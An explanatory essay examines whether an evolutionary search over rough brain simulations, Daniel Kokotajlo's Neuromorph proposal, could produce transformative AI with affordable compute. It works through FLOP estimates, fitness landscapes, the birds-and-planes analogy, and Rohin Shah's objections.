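# Could an evolutionary search over brain-inspired networks produce transformative AI without copying the brain in detail?

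## What the question is

Brains are a working example of general intelligence, and some researchers hope to build AI by borrowing from them. Some think the builder must reproduce the brain in fine detail, because nobody knows which details matter. Others think the builder can start with rough imitations, have a computer vary them at random, keep the versions that perform best, and repeat until the search finds the important features without anyone having identified them in advance. The question is whether such a search, using an amount of computing power that someone could afford, could produce AI powerful enough to transform the world.

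The question arose in the debate over how much computation transformative AI needs, which grew around a forecast that the researcher Ajeya Cotra drafted in 2020. In reply, Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) listed what one might build with a trillion times more computing power. One item, Neuromorph, was a search over simulations that resemble a brain only roughly.

Both writers had in mind "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Cotra explained in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, that the definition deliberately considers only impact on the world, so a system could qualify without having feelings or resembling a human mind. Since nobody can measure impact in advance, Cotra forecast a more concrete quantity, the computation needed to train a single model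 that would bring about the change with many copies at work everywhere.

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, an explainer of Cotra's forecast, uses two measures of computation with confusingly similar names. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and the total number of FLOP measures how much computation a whole training run took. FLOP/s is the number of these operations that a machine (or, by analogy, a brain) performs each second. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs a little under 10^20 FLOP in a day. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which would take that machine about ten years. Forecasters usually compare such numbers in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because their estimates are seldom precise enough for finer comparisons.

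### Emulation, search and scaling

Three quite different projects tend to run together in discussions of brains and AI.

One is brain emulation, which *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines as a model that matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. A model that matches the outputs by any other means is only a simulation. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent a plausible answer. An emulation would hold the memory or report that it was missing.

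An emulator therefore needs recordings of a real brain's activity, a map of its wiring, and a way to run the result in a real or virtual body. The shorter web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets a minimum that includes nearly all the neurons, an accurate wiring map at the level of individual synapses, and a variety of cell types. Scientists have complete maps of this kind, known as connectomes, only for small animals. The largest piece of human brain mapped in this detail is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole.

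Even a complete connectome gives only the number of synapses between two neurons, not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* These omissions matter when judging claims of brain emulation. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of a fruit fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company's published brain model builds on earlier work that, by Mineault's account, gave every neuron the same parameters and scaled every connection by one global constant. Such a uniform model is hard to reconcile with a minimum that includes diverse cell types.

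The second project is a search over brain-inspired networks, which borrow some features of brains without reproducing any particular brain. One commonly borrowed feature is the spike. An ordinary artificial unit passes on a number, whereas a spiking unit has an internal voltage that rises with input and leaks away over time. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the unit fires an all-or-nothing pulse. Suppose half the voltage leaks away at each step, the threshold is 1 and the input is a steady 0.6. The voltage goes to 0.6, then 0.9 (half of 0.6, plus 0.6), then 1.05, at which point the unit fires and resets to zero. *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search over networks of such units, none of which corresponds to a cell in any animal. A searcher judges the resulting network by how well it performs,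 not by how closely it resembles a brain. The Neuromorph proposal starts from a brain scan but also belongs here, because it counts as a success if the simulation is intelligent, regardless of whose brain was scanned.

Finally, conventional scaling means enlarging a network that people designed and training it for longer on more data. Two examples from Kokotajlo's list are "OmegaStar", which is DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar enlarged by seven orders of magnitude, and "GPT-7", a language model with 10^17 adjustable numbers. Most of the progress since 2020 has come from this approach. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at Cotra's forecast, attributes that progress to giant data centres and steady improvements in algorithms. Those improvements make scaling slightly harder to distinguish from evolutionary search, because engineers who try changes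 to a network and keep the ones that help are doing a slow search by hand, though they choose which changes to try and usually have a reason.

People easily confuse these projects, as they did with the fruit fly. After researchers released a new fly connectome in 2026, many videos of "fly brains" playing video games appeared online. Mineault examined the demos whose source he could find and saw that several trained a very flexible controller on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself by training, which made the fly's wiring irrelevant. We learn little about emulation from such demos, and they aren't searches over designs either.

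### Architecture, weights and two loops

A network's architecture specifies its units, how they connect, and the rules by which they update. The weights are the numbers attached to the connections, and they change as the network learns. Two networks with the same architecture can do very different things because their weights differ.

Engineers usually set the weights by gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the network's error, then adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In *TRON*, Zacharopoulos, Bekou and colleagues (2026) observe that this is highly effective for the weights of a fixed network but poorly suited to searching over architectures. A connection is either present or absent, so there is no slope between the two to follow. Some methods get around this by blending several options and adjusting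 the blend, but the search can then choose only from options that somebody specified beforehand.

Choosing an architecture is therefore a problem with another problem inside it. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search with Dual Contrastive Learning*, write it as two nested maximisations. In simplified notation, with α for an architecture and w for its weights:

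best α = the α with the highest score(α, w*(α)) on evaluation data,

where w*(α) = the w with the highest score(α, w) on training data.

The first line is the outer loop, which compares designs after they have learned. The second is the inner loop, in which one design learns. Each step of the outer loop requires running the inner loop or a substitute that needs less computation.

*Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2025) reports a small experiment of this kind. It evolved a population of 150 simulated animals that forage on a grid, where colour distinguishes food from poison. Each animal learns for 100,000 time steps and then gets a score on new episodes. The best 15 become parents, and the cycle repeats for 400 generations. Offspring inherit, with mutations, their parents' architecture, starting weights and learning settings,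 but nothing their parents learned, so each generation has to learn the task again.

The inner loop doesn't have to use gradient descent. In a similar experiment, *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (2026), the animals learn by a Hebbian rule, a type of rule borrowed from neuroscience in which the change to a connection depends on the activity of the two units it joins. Evolution sets learning parameters for each connection, so the outer loop searches partly over ways of learning. This makes the larger question interesting, because if a search can find a good way to learn, the builder doesn't have to understand one first.

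### An evolutionary search, step by step

An evolutionary search begins with a population of candidates. The computer scores each one using a fitness function, selects the higher-scoring ones, makes altered copies of them, and repeats the process with the copies. The alterations may be mutations, which change one feature at random, or crossovers, which combine features from two parents.

In an invented example, the task is to report whether a tone sounded a second ago, so a network that guesses will be right 50% of the time. The candidates are spiking networks that differ in their number of units, whether they have feedback connections, and how fast their voltage leaks away. The computer trains and tests each one.

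| Generation | Candidate | Units | Feedback | Leak | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | no | fast | 50% |
| 1 | B | 20 | no | slow | 62% |
| 1 | C | 20 | yes | fast | 66% |
| 1 | D | 40 | no | fast | 53% |
| 2 | B (kept) | 20 | no | slow | 62% |
| 2 | C (kept) | 20 | yes | fast | 66% |
| 2 | E (mutant of B) | 10 | no | slow | 57% |
| 2 | F (cross of B and C) | 20 | yes | slow | 81% |

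A and D drop out after the first generation. E is a mutation that failed, as most do. F combines two features that each help a network remember earlier inputs, although nobody told the computer that the task was about memory. C and F will be parents in the next round.

Evolutionary searches differ in how they choose which candidates to copy. Esteban Real's *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures* (2018), from Google, describes an experiment that began with a thousand identical, very simple image classifiers. At each step the computer picked two at random and replaced the less accurate one with a mutated copy of the other. Picking small groups and breeding from the best member is called tournament selection. *Evaluating a Novel Neuroevolution and Neural Architecture Search System* (2025) describes an alternative, a roulette wheel on which fitter candidates occupy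 larger slices but weak ones still have some chance of being picked.

Real's team deliberately kept the mutations simple, such as removing an operation, adding a connection that skips some layers, or changing the learning rate. If a single mutation could have turned a starter network into a famous human design, the search would have returned an answer that its programmers had put there. Even so, humans had invented the components the search used, and Real compares the result to a house made of high-quality bricks. When a search succeeds, some of the credit belongs to selection and some to the people who decided what the search could build.

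The choice of fitness function can also make a search fail. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* (2019) describes how Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman evolved controllers for virtual robots in a maze. When they scored robots on how close they were to the exit in a straight line, only 3 of 40 runs produced a successful robot, because robots got stuck in dead ends that pointed toward the exit. When they scored robots on how much their behaviour differed from that of earlier robots, 39 runs succeeded. Success is easy to identify in a maze, but it is much less obvious what to reward in a crude early network that might have intelligent descendants many generations later.

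### Why scoring takes most of the computation

An evolutionary search needs little computing to produce a new candidate but much more to evaluate it, because it has to build, train and test the network before it can score it. Zhang and colleagues work through a typical case with a standard set of small images. One full training run may take about 17 hours on a single graphics chip (GPU), the kind of processor on which most AI runs. At that rate, a search through 1,000 candidates takes about 700 days on one chip, or 35 days on 20 chips.

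The search over spiking networks by Zhao and colleagues shows this imbalance. They used a language model to write the candidate designs, which cost about $170 for the whole search. Training the 151 new candidates took an estimated 3,171 GPU-hours, or about 21 GPU-hours each, even though the networks and tasks were small.

Researchers reduce the computation by training candidates briefly or on part of the data. They can also fit a second model that predicts a design's score from its description, then train only the promising designs. But the predictor has to learn from designs that have already been fully trained, and Zhang and colleagues warn that its errors can steer the search towards poor designs. *ONNX-Net* (2025), which offers a predictor built on 650,000 designs with known scores, still describes the field as "bottlenecked by expensive performance evaluation".

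The computation needed to search over brain-like networks is roughly the number of candidates, times the FLOP/s needed to run one, times the number of seconds it must run before its score is informative. The foraging experiment used tiny networks, yet a single run took 6 billion steps of learning (150 animals, 400 generations, 100,000 steps each). A candidate for general intelligence would be far larger, and the running time may be the hardest factor to reduce. A one-minute test can't identify a network that learns well over months, and tests that are too short will tend to select networks that learn fast and then stop.

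## The argument that a cheap search would be enough

Kokotajlo's Neuromorph proposal gives a number for every factor that determines how much compute a search needs, from the number of candidates to how long each must run. The idea came from the AI researcher Connor Leahy and takes up only four short paragraphs of *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. Most of the argument for it is in Kokotajlo's replies to commenters and in an essay about birds and aeroplanes that he published two months earlier.

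In Kokotajlo's thought experiment, every computer becomes a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match, and AI research otherwise continues as before. AlphaStar and GPT-3 each took roughly 10^23 FLOP to train, so a comparable project in this scenario could use about 10^35 FLOP. Kokotajlo asks what people could build with that much compute by the end of 2020.

### From a rough scan to a search

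The builders start by scanning someone's brain. They make a simulated brain that matches the scan as closely as they can, and fill in any missing details at random, within biologically plausible limits. Then they run the simulation for a simulated year, with the relevant parts of a body and a virtual environment to act in. Kokotajlo expects the first attempt to produce gibberish, but a year gives the simulated brain time to learn something. Next the builders vary the set-up, including the simulation's parameters, the rules for how its neurons change and its starting conditions, and run it again. They do this for 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains each.

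Kokotajlo names gradient descent as the method for choosing the variations. But gradient descent is poorly suited to choosing between designs, such as the different rules and wiring included in this search. In later comments he writes of "generations of selection", which fits the proposal better.

The scan gives the search a starting point. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay that draws on the 2025 report on brain emulation, divides emulation into two problems. Scanning is reading out which neurons connect to which, and how strongly, while "functionalization" is learning the rules by which neurons compute and how these change over time. An emulator has to solve both. A Neuromorph builder uses whatever scanning can supply and leaves the remaining wiring, and much of the uncertainty about the rules, to the search.

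This makes the proposal much more tolerant of bad data. Experts who corrected the automated tracing of a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that a whole brain would take about 300 billion person-hours at that rate, although AI is rapidly improving the automated tracing. A Neuromorph builder could skip the corrections and treat every doubtful connection as another unknown, but each unknown adds to what the search has to find.

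Kokotajlo answers this worry in a footnote to *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. Children have far too many neurons for their genes to specify much about how each connects to the others, yet children learn. The human genome has no room for very complicated instructions, so whatever the search needs to find can't be very complicated.

*Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* puts the human genome at about 1.5 gigabytes, of which evolution has conserved only about 8% across mammals. A human brain has at least 10^14 synapses, and identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would fill over 450 terabytes, about 300,000 times the size of the genome. The genes must therefore contain something like a recipe for growing a brain, with experience supplying most of the detail.

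But a short recipe can still be hard to find. An encryption key may be only 16 bytes long, but nobody can find one by guessing, because a guess that is nearly right works no better than one that is completely wrong. The small genome helps the search only if brains with part of the recipe score better than brains with none of it, so that selection can build on partial recipes. Kokotajlo doesn't address this in the footnote, where he says he is out of his depth.

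### The arithmetic

The estimate of the computation needed for each simulated brain is based on the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for how a neuron's voltage changes as charged atoms flow through channels in its membrane. Running the model takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron. The calculation below uses a round figure of 100 billion neurons.

| What the computer runs | Calculation | Result |
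|---|---|---|
| One brain for one second | 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP per neuron × 10^11 neurons | 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP |
| One brain for one year | × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| One generation | × 10^5 brains | 3.8 × 10^29 FLOP |
| The whole search | × 10^5 generations | 3.8 × 10^34 FLOP |

Kokotajlo rounds the computation for a simulated year up to 10^25 FLOP, which brings the total for the search to 10^35 FLOP. The rounded figure is about 2.6 times the original, and that margin has to cover the bodies and the virtual environment because he makes no separate allowance for them. Even before rounding, a single candidate takes about twelve times as much computation as training GPT-3 did, and the search runs ten billion candidates. The total is small only compared with Cotra's estimate of about 10^41 FLOP for evolution itself.

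Two of the inputs could easily be too low. Kokotajlo thought the Hodgkin–Huxley model was the most detailed available as of 2008, then added a correction after hearing that more detailed ones exist. One simulated year may also be too short to test a candidate. In *What more compute does for brain-like models* (2022), the former neuroscientist Nathan Helm-Burger, who is more optimistic than Kokotajlo about simulating brains, allows 15 simulated years to train a single simulated brain. If every candidate needed that long, the same budget would cover only one-fifteenth as many.

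The generations have to run one after another, so to fit 100,000 of them into five years, each must finish in about 26 minutes. This is possible in the thought experiment because its computers are faster. A trillion times as many ordinary computers could run more brains side by side, but they couldn't necessarily get through a simulated year in 26 minutes.

### What the search would find

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the proposal left far too much unspecified. Replying to him in the comments on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* in 2021, Kokotajlo said that if the project worked, he would expect a few generations of selection to produce brains that work more or less like ordinary artificial networks. They would be decent at learning from rewards and predicting text, about as good as "GPT-5 or so" (GPT-5 was then hypothetical), with plenty of glitches and weaknesses.

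Further selection would gradually improve them. It would rediscover many of the tricks that evolution put into the brain, such as specialised modules, but far from all of them, and it would bypass others by finding different improvements. Kokotajlo would be extremely surprised if the result were recognisably the person whose brain was scanned, and mildly surprised if it seemed human-like at all. He thinks it probably wouldn't be smarter than a human. It could still be transformative by being competent, able to pursue goals, and faster and cheaper than a person. It would be cheap to run in the thought experiment, where computing power is a trillion times more plentiful.

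Why expect even the early candidates to work? Kokotajlo had heard that neural networks "want to work", meaning that many different designs learn something when trained. He also argued that the designs behind GPT-3 and AlphaStar are simple enough that a search over brain-like simulations would surely try something similar. If so, the search should do no worse than ordinary networks of the same size. I find this the weakest step in most versions of the argument

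A design that learns well by one method may learn nothing by another. Engineers trained GPT-3 and AlphaStar by gradient descent, but the simulated brains would have to learn by whatever rules the builders and the search gave their neurons.

In a later review of *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, the blogger nostalgebraist raised the broader objection that Kokotajlo's examples describe how much computation each project would use but leave the reader to imagine the results. One of the other projects, Amp(GPT-7), includes an evolutionary search with 50,000 generations of 50,000 candidates. Nostalgebraist calculated that GPT-3's training budget would have covered a smaller version, with about 1,600 generations of 1,600 candidates, and asked why nobody had run it. If 1,600 generations are too few, it is unclear why 50,000 would be enough. The same is true of Neuromorph's 100,000, since nothing connects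 that number to any level of ability.

Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued much more for his designs. He said he had lacked the space and was also wary of publishing convincing sketches of how to build powerful AI. The obvious small version of Neuromorph would use a small animal, and Shah proposed a worm with 302 neurons.

### Birds and planes

The more general case for optimism is that brains may be much harder to understand than to match. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Kokotajlo criticises a common form of argument that transformative AI must be far away because the brain has some important property that we don't know how to give to AI and that evolution took a long time to produce.

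He imagines the same debate about flying machines in the late 1800s. An optimist predicts that people will fly within a few years of building engines with a better power-to-weight ratio than bird muscle. A sceptic replies that nobody understands how birds soar or steer, and that evolution needed billions of generations to make them. The sceptic adds that perhaps engineers will have to do the same, adjusting their blueprints after each generation of machines crashes.

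Kokotajlo guessed, before he had any data, that the power-to-weight ratio of engines had been the crucial variable in achieving powered flight. He then found that the Wright brothers' engine had a ratio close to that of bird muscle, and his research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for other engines of the period. The ratio improved over time, and powered flight arrived at about the point where engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that progress in engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, while insight and experiment determined who invented it.

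The data are rough. Nanjajjar couldn't find figures for many engines, the bird figure comes from a single species, and many of the steam engine figures use the weight of a whole locomotive. Kokotajlo thinks correcting these problems wouldn't change the result much. A bigger limitation is that the comparison covers only one invention, which Kokotajlo chose knowing how it had turned out. He calls the comparison weak evidence and would like to see a study of other attempts to build something that nature had already made.

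The essay is stronger on why a complicated brain tells us so little. Suppose that a simple network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for transformative AI. Kokotajlo gives five reasons why our brains would look just as complicated as they do now:

1. Evolved creatures are generally complex and mysterious to us, even where a simple design would do the job. The theory of flapping flight is still incomplete, long after the invention of the aeroplane.
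2. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, slow the animal down and make birth more difficult. Clever modules that save space are a better deal.
3. Animals can't easily get ten times more experience either, because a longer childhood gives them more chances to be eaten. Instincts save them from having to learn everything.
4. Evolution is already testing millions of individuals over millions of generations, so it gets clever optimisations more or less for free.
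5. A very capable brain with no instincts might not care about reproducing. Much of the brain's complexity may serve to give an animal the right goals, and add nothing to its abilities.

These reasons also suggest which features of the brain a search could leave out. An artificial network doesn't need to be small enough for childbirth or have a drive to mate. The reasons imply that the brain would be just as complicated whether or not a simple design would work, so its complexity is poor evidence either way, but they don't show that a simple design would work.

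### Why size might make the search easier

Computation can make up for missing ideas by making a search possible. Kokotajlo thinks that it can help even more by making the problem easier. With engines a hundred times more powerful for their weight, people could fly in very crude machines, such as a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip. He argues that with more power, more of the possible designs fly, so an inventor is more likely to come across one. He doesn't claim that every failed design would work if it were bigger. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, for example, wouldn't have flown with a better engine.

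As an invented example, suppose Neuromorph's compute budget covers 10^10 candidates and one design in 10^12 works. The expected number of successes is only 0.01, so the search will probably fail. If each network is ten times larger and runs for ten times as long, each test takes about a hundred times as much compute, so the same budget covers only 10^8 candidates. If one design in 10^7 now works, the expected number of successes rises to ten. If only one in 10^11 works, it falls to 0.001. The larger networks help only if they make working designs more than a hundred times as common. Kokotajlo points to plenty of evidence that bigger networks perform better, but that evidence mostly concerns designs that already worked.

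He says that to change his mind, someone would have to show that transformative AI probably needs some property of the brain that AI now lacks, and that engineers won't work out how to provide it soon after they can make AI large enough and train it for long enough. Engineers could use search, human ingenuity and hints from biology, and greater size would make all of this easier.

Kokotajlo applies this to data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. The simple argument is that humans learn from far less data than AI does, so AI must be far from transformative. He replies that a bird that used energy as wastefully as an aeroplane would soon die, yet aeroplanes are useful. He then constructs a better argument. An AI that ran a company or designed chips would have to learn quickly, because otherwise the world would change and it would make expensive mistakes before it had enough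 experience. Researchers have tried for decades to make AI learn as efficiently as people do. Larger networks do need less data, but if the trend continues, they might still need more than humans do even after growing by several more orders of magnitude. And since evolution took so long, a search for a better learning method might need many generations of large populations.

Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but doesn't accept it. He hadn't checked its factual claims, some of which seemed false to him, and he suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight was far off because of energy efficiency or the difficulty of steering. Neuromorph's search, with 10^10 candidates, is the kind of large search we might need if the argument is right, so even someone who finds the argument convincing could think Neuromorph has a chance.

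But the aeroplane analogy supports Neuromorph less directly than it supports conventional scaling. The aeroplane's inventors didn't start with a rough copy of a bird and evolve better versions from it. If simple, inefficient designs are good enough, AI developers may not need to simulate neurons at all.

### How likely Kokotajlo thought it was

Kokotajlo's best-known number, 90%, is his probability that transformative AI would appear by the end of 2020 in the thought experiment, with people pursuing all five of his projects and any others they thought of. His own reasoning gave 99% before he allowed for unknowns and other people's disagreement. Cotra's forecast implied about 50%. These figures cover all the projects together, so none of them is the probability that Neuromorph in particular would work.

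He was less confident about Neuromorph on its own. In his reply to Shah in the comments on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he called it the least likely of the five to succeed, though "still more than 50%", and said he wasn't at all confident. Later in the exchange, he said it was somewhat plausible, but less than 50% likely, that the search would match ordinary networks and never do significantly better. He also said he was revising his view of Neuromorph downwards because of Shah's criticism, but he didn't give a new number.

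Helm-Burger reached a much higher figure by different reasoning. He was about 95% confident that twelve more orders of magnitude of compute would be enough, provided that the builders used the Blue Brain Project's model, a very detailed simulation of rodent cortex. He thinks this model already contains nearly everything that matters, along with a lot that doesn't. He gave each of the less detailed models he considered only about a 5% chance. Shah predicted that the detailed model would fail too, and Kokotajlo wrote in the comments on *What more compute does for brain-like models* that he wasn't convinced yet. Helm-Burger's confidence therefore does little to support Neuromorph, which depends on a rough model and a search that makes up for its faults.

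Kokotajlo meant 10^35 FLOP as an upper limit, and nobody, including him, expected to have that much soon. If 10^35 would almost certainly be enough, then the true requirement is somewhere below it, and some of the probability should go to amounts that people could buy within a decade or so. In *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”* (2021), Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret found the five projects worrying but thought that Kokotajlo hadn't worked them out in enough detail. In the discussion afterward, one of the reviewers objected to the inference itself, asking why an explanation of how to make something with 10^12 dollars should lead anyone to conclude that 10^6 dollars might be enough.

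Kokotajlo answered with an analogy. Suppose you have no idea how much steel a local bridge will need, and then learn how much went into the longest bridge in the world. You can rule out any larger amount, and every smaller amount becomes more likely. Another commenter on *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”* showed that ruling out the largest values doesn't always make every smaller value more likely. Suppose you toss two coins and score 1 if the first is heads, 2 if only the second is heads, and 3 if both are tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. If you see that the second coin is heads, a score of 3 is impossible, but the chance of a 1 is still 50%, while the chance of a 2 rises from 25% to 50%.

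Neuromorph looks more like the coins than the bridge, because its search shrinks very quickly as the budget falls. At Kokotajlo's price of 10^25 FLOP per simulated year:

| Budget | Simulated brain-years | For example |
|---|---|---|
| 10^35 FLOP | 10 billion | 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains |
| 10^33 FLOP | 100 million | 10,000 generations of 10,000 brains |
| 10^29 FLOP | 10,000 | 100 generations of 100 brains |
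| 10^25 FLOP | 1 | one brain, with no search |

In his comments on the review, Kokotajlo says his overall argument would have worked almost as well with ten extra orders of magnitude, which corresponds to the second row. With six, a Neuromorph project could test only 10,000 brains. Someone could be sure that the full search would succeed and still doubt that a search of 10,000 brains would.

Neuromorph did offer some insurance against language models falling short. When Kokotajlo later listed ways he could be wrong, he gave a 20% chance that larger language models would stop improving as expected. That would probably rule out Amp(GPT-7), and perhaps OmegaStar too, but he thought Neuromorph would be largely unaffected.

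In a later exchange with another forecaster, Kokotajlo granted that Neuromorph added some probability to the total "but not much". He also agreed that it did poorly on a simple test of whether someone could have said the same thing in an earlier era. An argument that would have sounded equally good decades ago, when transformative AI was nowhere near, isn't much of a reason to think that it is near now. Kokotajlo thinks that his projects based on scaling pass this test. In 2010 nobody had the measurements showing that language models improve steadily with size, and experts who read a description of Amp(GPT-7) would probably have doubted that it could write grammatical English. Neuromorph relies on no such measurements. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations date from 1952, so a forecaster in 1980 could have proposed running them on a vastly faster computer and selecting the brains that worked.

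## The objection that too much is left unspecified

Rohin Shah objects that Neuromorph leaves too many design decisions open, and that a search would run out of computing power before it settled them. For example, the Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe how one neuron's voltage changes, but a builder would still have to work out how to wire 100 billion neurons together, what signals to send them, and how to alter the design after a failure.

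### What the builder would have to decide

Shah gave five examples of unspecified details in the comments on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. One is whether a random network with roughly the right number of connections per neuron would be enough, or whether the exact pattern of connections matters. The scan would supply some of the pattern, but Kokotajlo planned to fill in the rest at random. The builder also has to choose how many neurons receive input from outside, and how those neurons connect to the ones that do the computing.

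The builder must also choose which hormone receptors to simulate and what sets the level of each hormone, because hormones affect neurons. Simulating an entire body might solve this, but Shah thought it would take far more computation.

It is also unclear how to produce a new brain for the next generation. Changing a few of the 10^14 synapses will probably have no noticeable effect, while changing a large share at random will probably ruin whatever worked. Animals largely avoid this problem because a mutation changes the genetic instructions for growing a brain, so one small change can alter a whole region in an orderly way. Shah asked whether the builder would have to simulate that growth too.

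Brains also change as they mature, so the builder has to choose between an infant's structure and an adult's. An adult's brain holds decades of learning, which filling the gaps at random could easily spoil. An infant's brain is made for learning, but after one simulated year it would have developed only as far as a one-year-old's.

Shah expects gibberish forever if the builder simply picks an answer to each question, and he thinks a search over all the possible answers would use up its budget very quickly.

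He didn't think that any of the five examples would necessarily make the project fail. His general view was that "there are lots of details; some will be devilishly difficult to handle", and that people discover which ones only by trying to build the thing. So convincing answers to all five wouldn't have changed his mind much. Kokotajlo would have had to show that the general view was wrong, or carry out the project.

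This fits most people's experience of engineering, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it, because it applies to every untried project, including those that later succeed. Shah said he had similar feelings about Kokotajlo's other four projects. Kokotajlo was sympathetic to the general scepticism, but he asked for a positive reason to think that a trillion times more compute and a few years of work would not be enough to fill in the missing details. Shah pointed to Cotra's forecast. He said that engineers don't usually improve much on evolution's designs, and that reproducing the brain with current technology might well take more than twelve extra orders of magnitude of compute. But that argument is about how much compute is needed, which is a separate question from whether the missing details are especially difficult.

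Nostalgebraist's complaint about missing results puts the burden of proof on those who defend the proposals. Nostalgebraist thought that one of Kokotajlo's five proposals, a plan to search over engineering designs in simulation, could be replaced by a sentence saying that more compute would presumably be useful for engineering simulations. Kokotajlo replied that he had hoped readers would attack specific proposals so that he could defend them in the comments. He would have been even happier to read an explanation of why none of the five would work. Shah's objection can't provide that explanation, because it concerns problems that nobody has run into yet.

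Small trials would reveal some of these problems using little compute. A mouse's brain has about 70 million neurons, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. At Kokotajlo's 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, simulating one for a year would take about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of what GPT-3 took to train. A team could work through many of the runs that produce gibberish at this scale, though it might meet new problems when it moved to a larger brain.

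### Whether a search could settle the open choices

Suppose a builder faces 20 open choices with ten options each, which makes 10^20 possible combinations, and can do 10^10 runs, the number in Kokotajlo's full search. If only one combination works and all the others score zero, the search is no better than random guessing. Finding the one that works might take all 10^20 runs, and 10^10 runs would have a one in ten billion chance of success.

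Now suppose that each correct choice raises the score a little, whatever the other choices are. The builder can try all ten options for one choice, keep the best, and move on to the next. With the same number of choices and options as before, this takes only 200 runs.

Researchers describe this difference with a fitness landscape, a map on which similar designs lie close together and the height of the ground is the score. When each choice helps separately, the landscape is a hill, and a search can climb it by taking any step that leads up. When only one combination works, the landscape is a flat plain with a single spike, and nothing on the plain shows where the spike is.

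Real choices probably depend on each other to some extent. The best learning rule for a neuron, for example, may depend on how quickly its voltage leaks away. We can represent this by sorting the 20 choices into groups, where a group raises the score only if every choice in it is right:

| Choices per group | Number of groups | Most runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 400,000 |
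| 10 | 2 | 20 billion |
| 20 | 1 | 10^20 |

A budget of ten billion runs is easily enough for groups of five, and gives roughly an even chance with groups of ten. So the search can handle quite a lot of interdependence, but past a certain point no realistic increase in the budget will help. The odds also depend on how many of the choices matter. If ten of the 20 make no difference, then 10^10 combinations work, and even blind guessing has about a 63% chance of finding one within the budget.

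Random variation in the scores is a smaller problem. If the right option adds one point on average, and chance typically moves a score by ten, the builder would need roughly 800 runs of each option to see the difference reliably. That would raise the total from 200 runs to 160,000, which is still a tiny part of the budget.

Shah and Kokotajlo thus disagree largely about the shape of the landscape. Shah's "gibberish" corresponds to a flat landscape, where different designs score the same. This could plausibly happen because one bad design choice can hide the effects of all the others. If a simulated brain's learning rule doesn't work, the brain will learn nothing however good its wiring is, so good and bad wiring get equal scores. This also happens if its neurons all fall silent or all fire at once.

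A builder could reward easier things first, such as stable activity, then a response to input, and then any sign of learning. This might let the search progress in steps instead of having to find intelligence all at once. But the builder would have to know which early signs lead to intelligence, and a sensible-looking score can leave a search stuck, as happened with the robots in the maze.

### What it means for networks to "want to work"

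Kokotajlo responded to the worry that the search would produce endless gibberish by saying that neural networks "want to work". If most badly specified networks still learn something, their scores will differ and selection can begin.

Engineers see something like this in ordinary networks. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, a practical guide, explains that a network with the wrong settings, such as the wrong model size or learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), rarely crashes. Most of the time it "will train but silently work a bit worse". The guide presents this as a warning, because an engineer who sees no error message doesn't know what to fix. The same behavior is fairly good news for an evolutionary search, which can make progress without identifying a candidate's mistakes, as long as candidates with fewer mistakes score higher.

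One search on Kokotajlo's list of projects benefited from a floor of this kind. Engineers evolved an antenna for the ST5 spacecraft mission, and a pair of the evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair a contractor had designed conventionally. Even a badly shaped antenna transmits something, so the search had differences in performance to select on from the start.

But these are mistakes in the settings of a method that works, whereas in Neuromorph the learning rule is itself one of the unknowns. The guide says a "fast and furious" approach to training doesn't work even for ordinary networks.

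The search may not find designs as simple as GPT-3's, even if Kokotajlo is right that they are among the possibilities. In the example with 20 choices, one of the 10^20 possible combinations works, but a blind search would almost certainly miss it.

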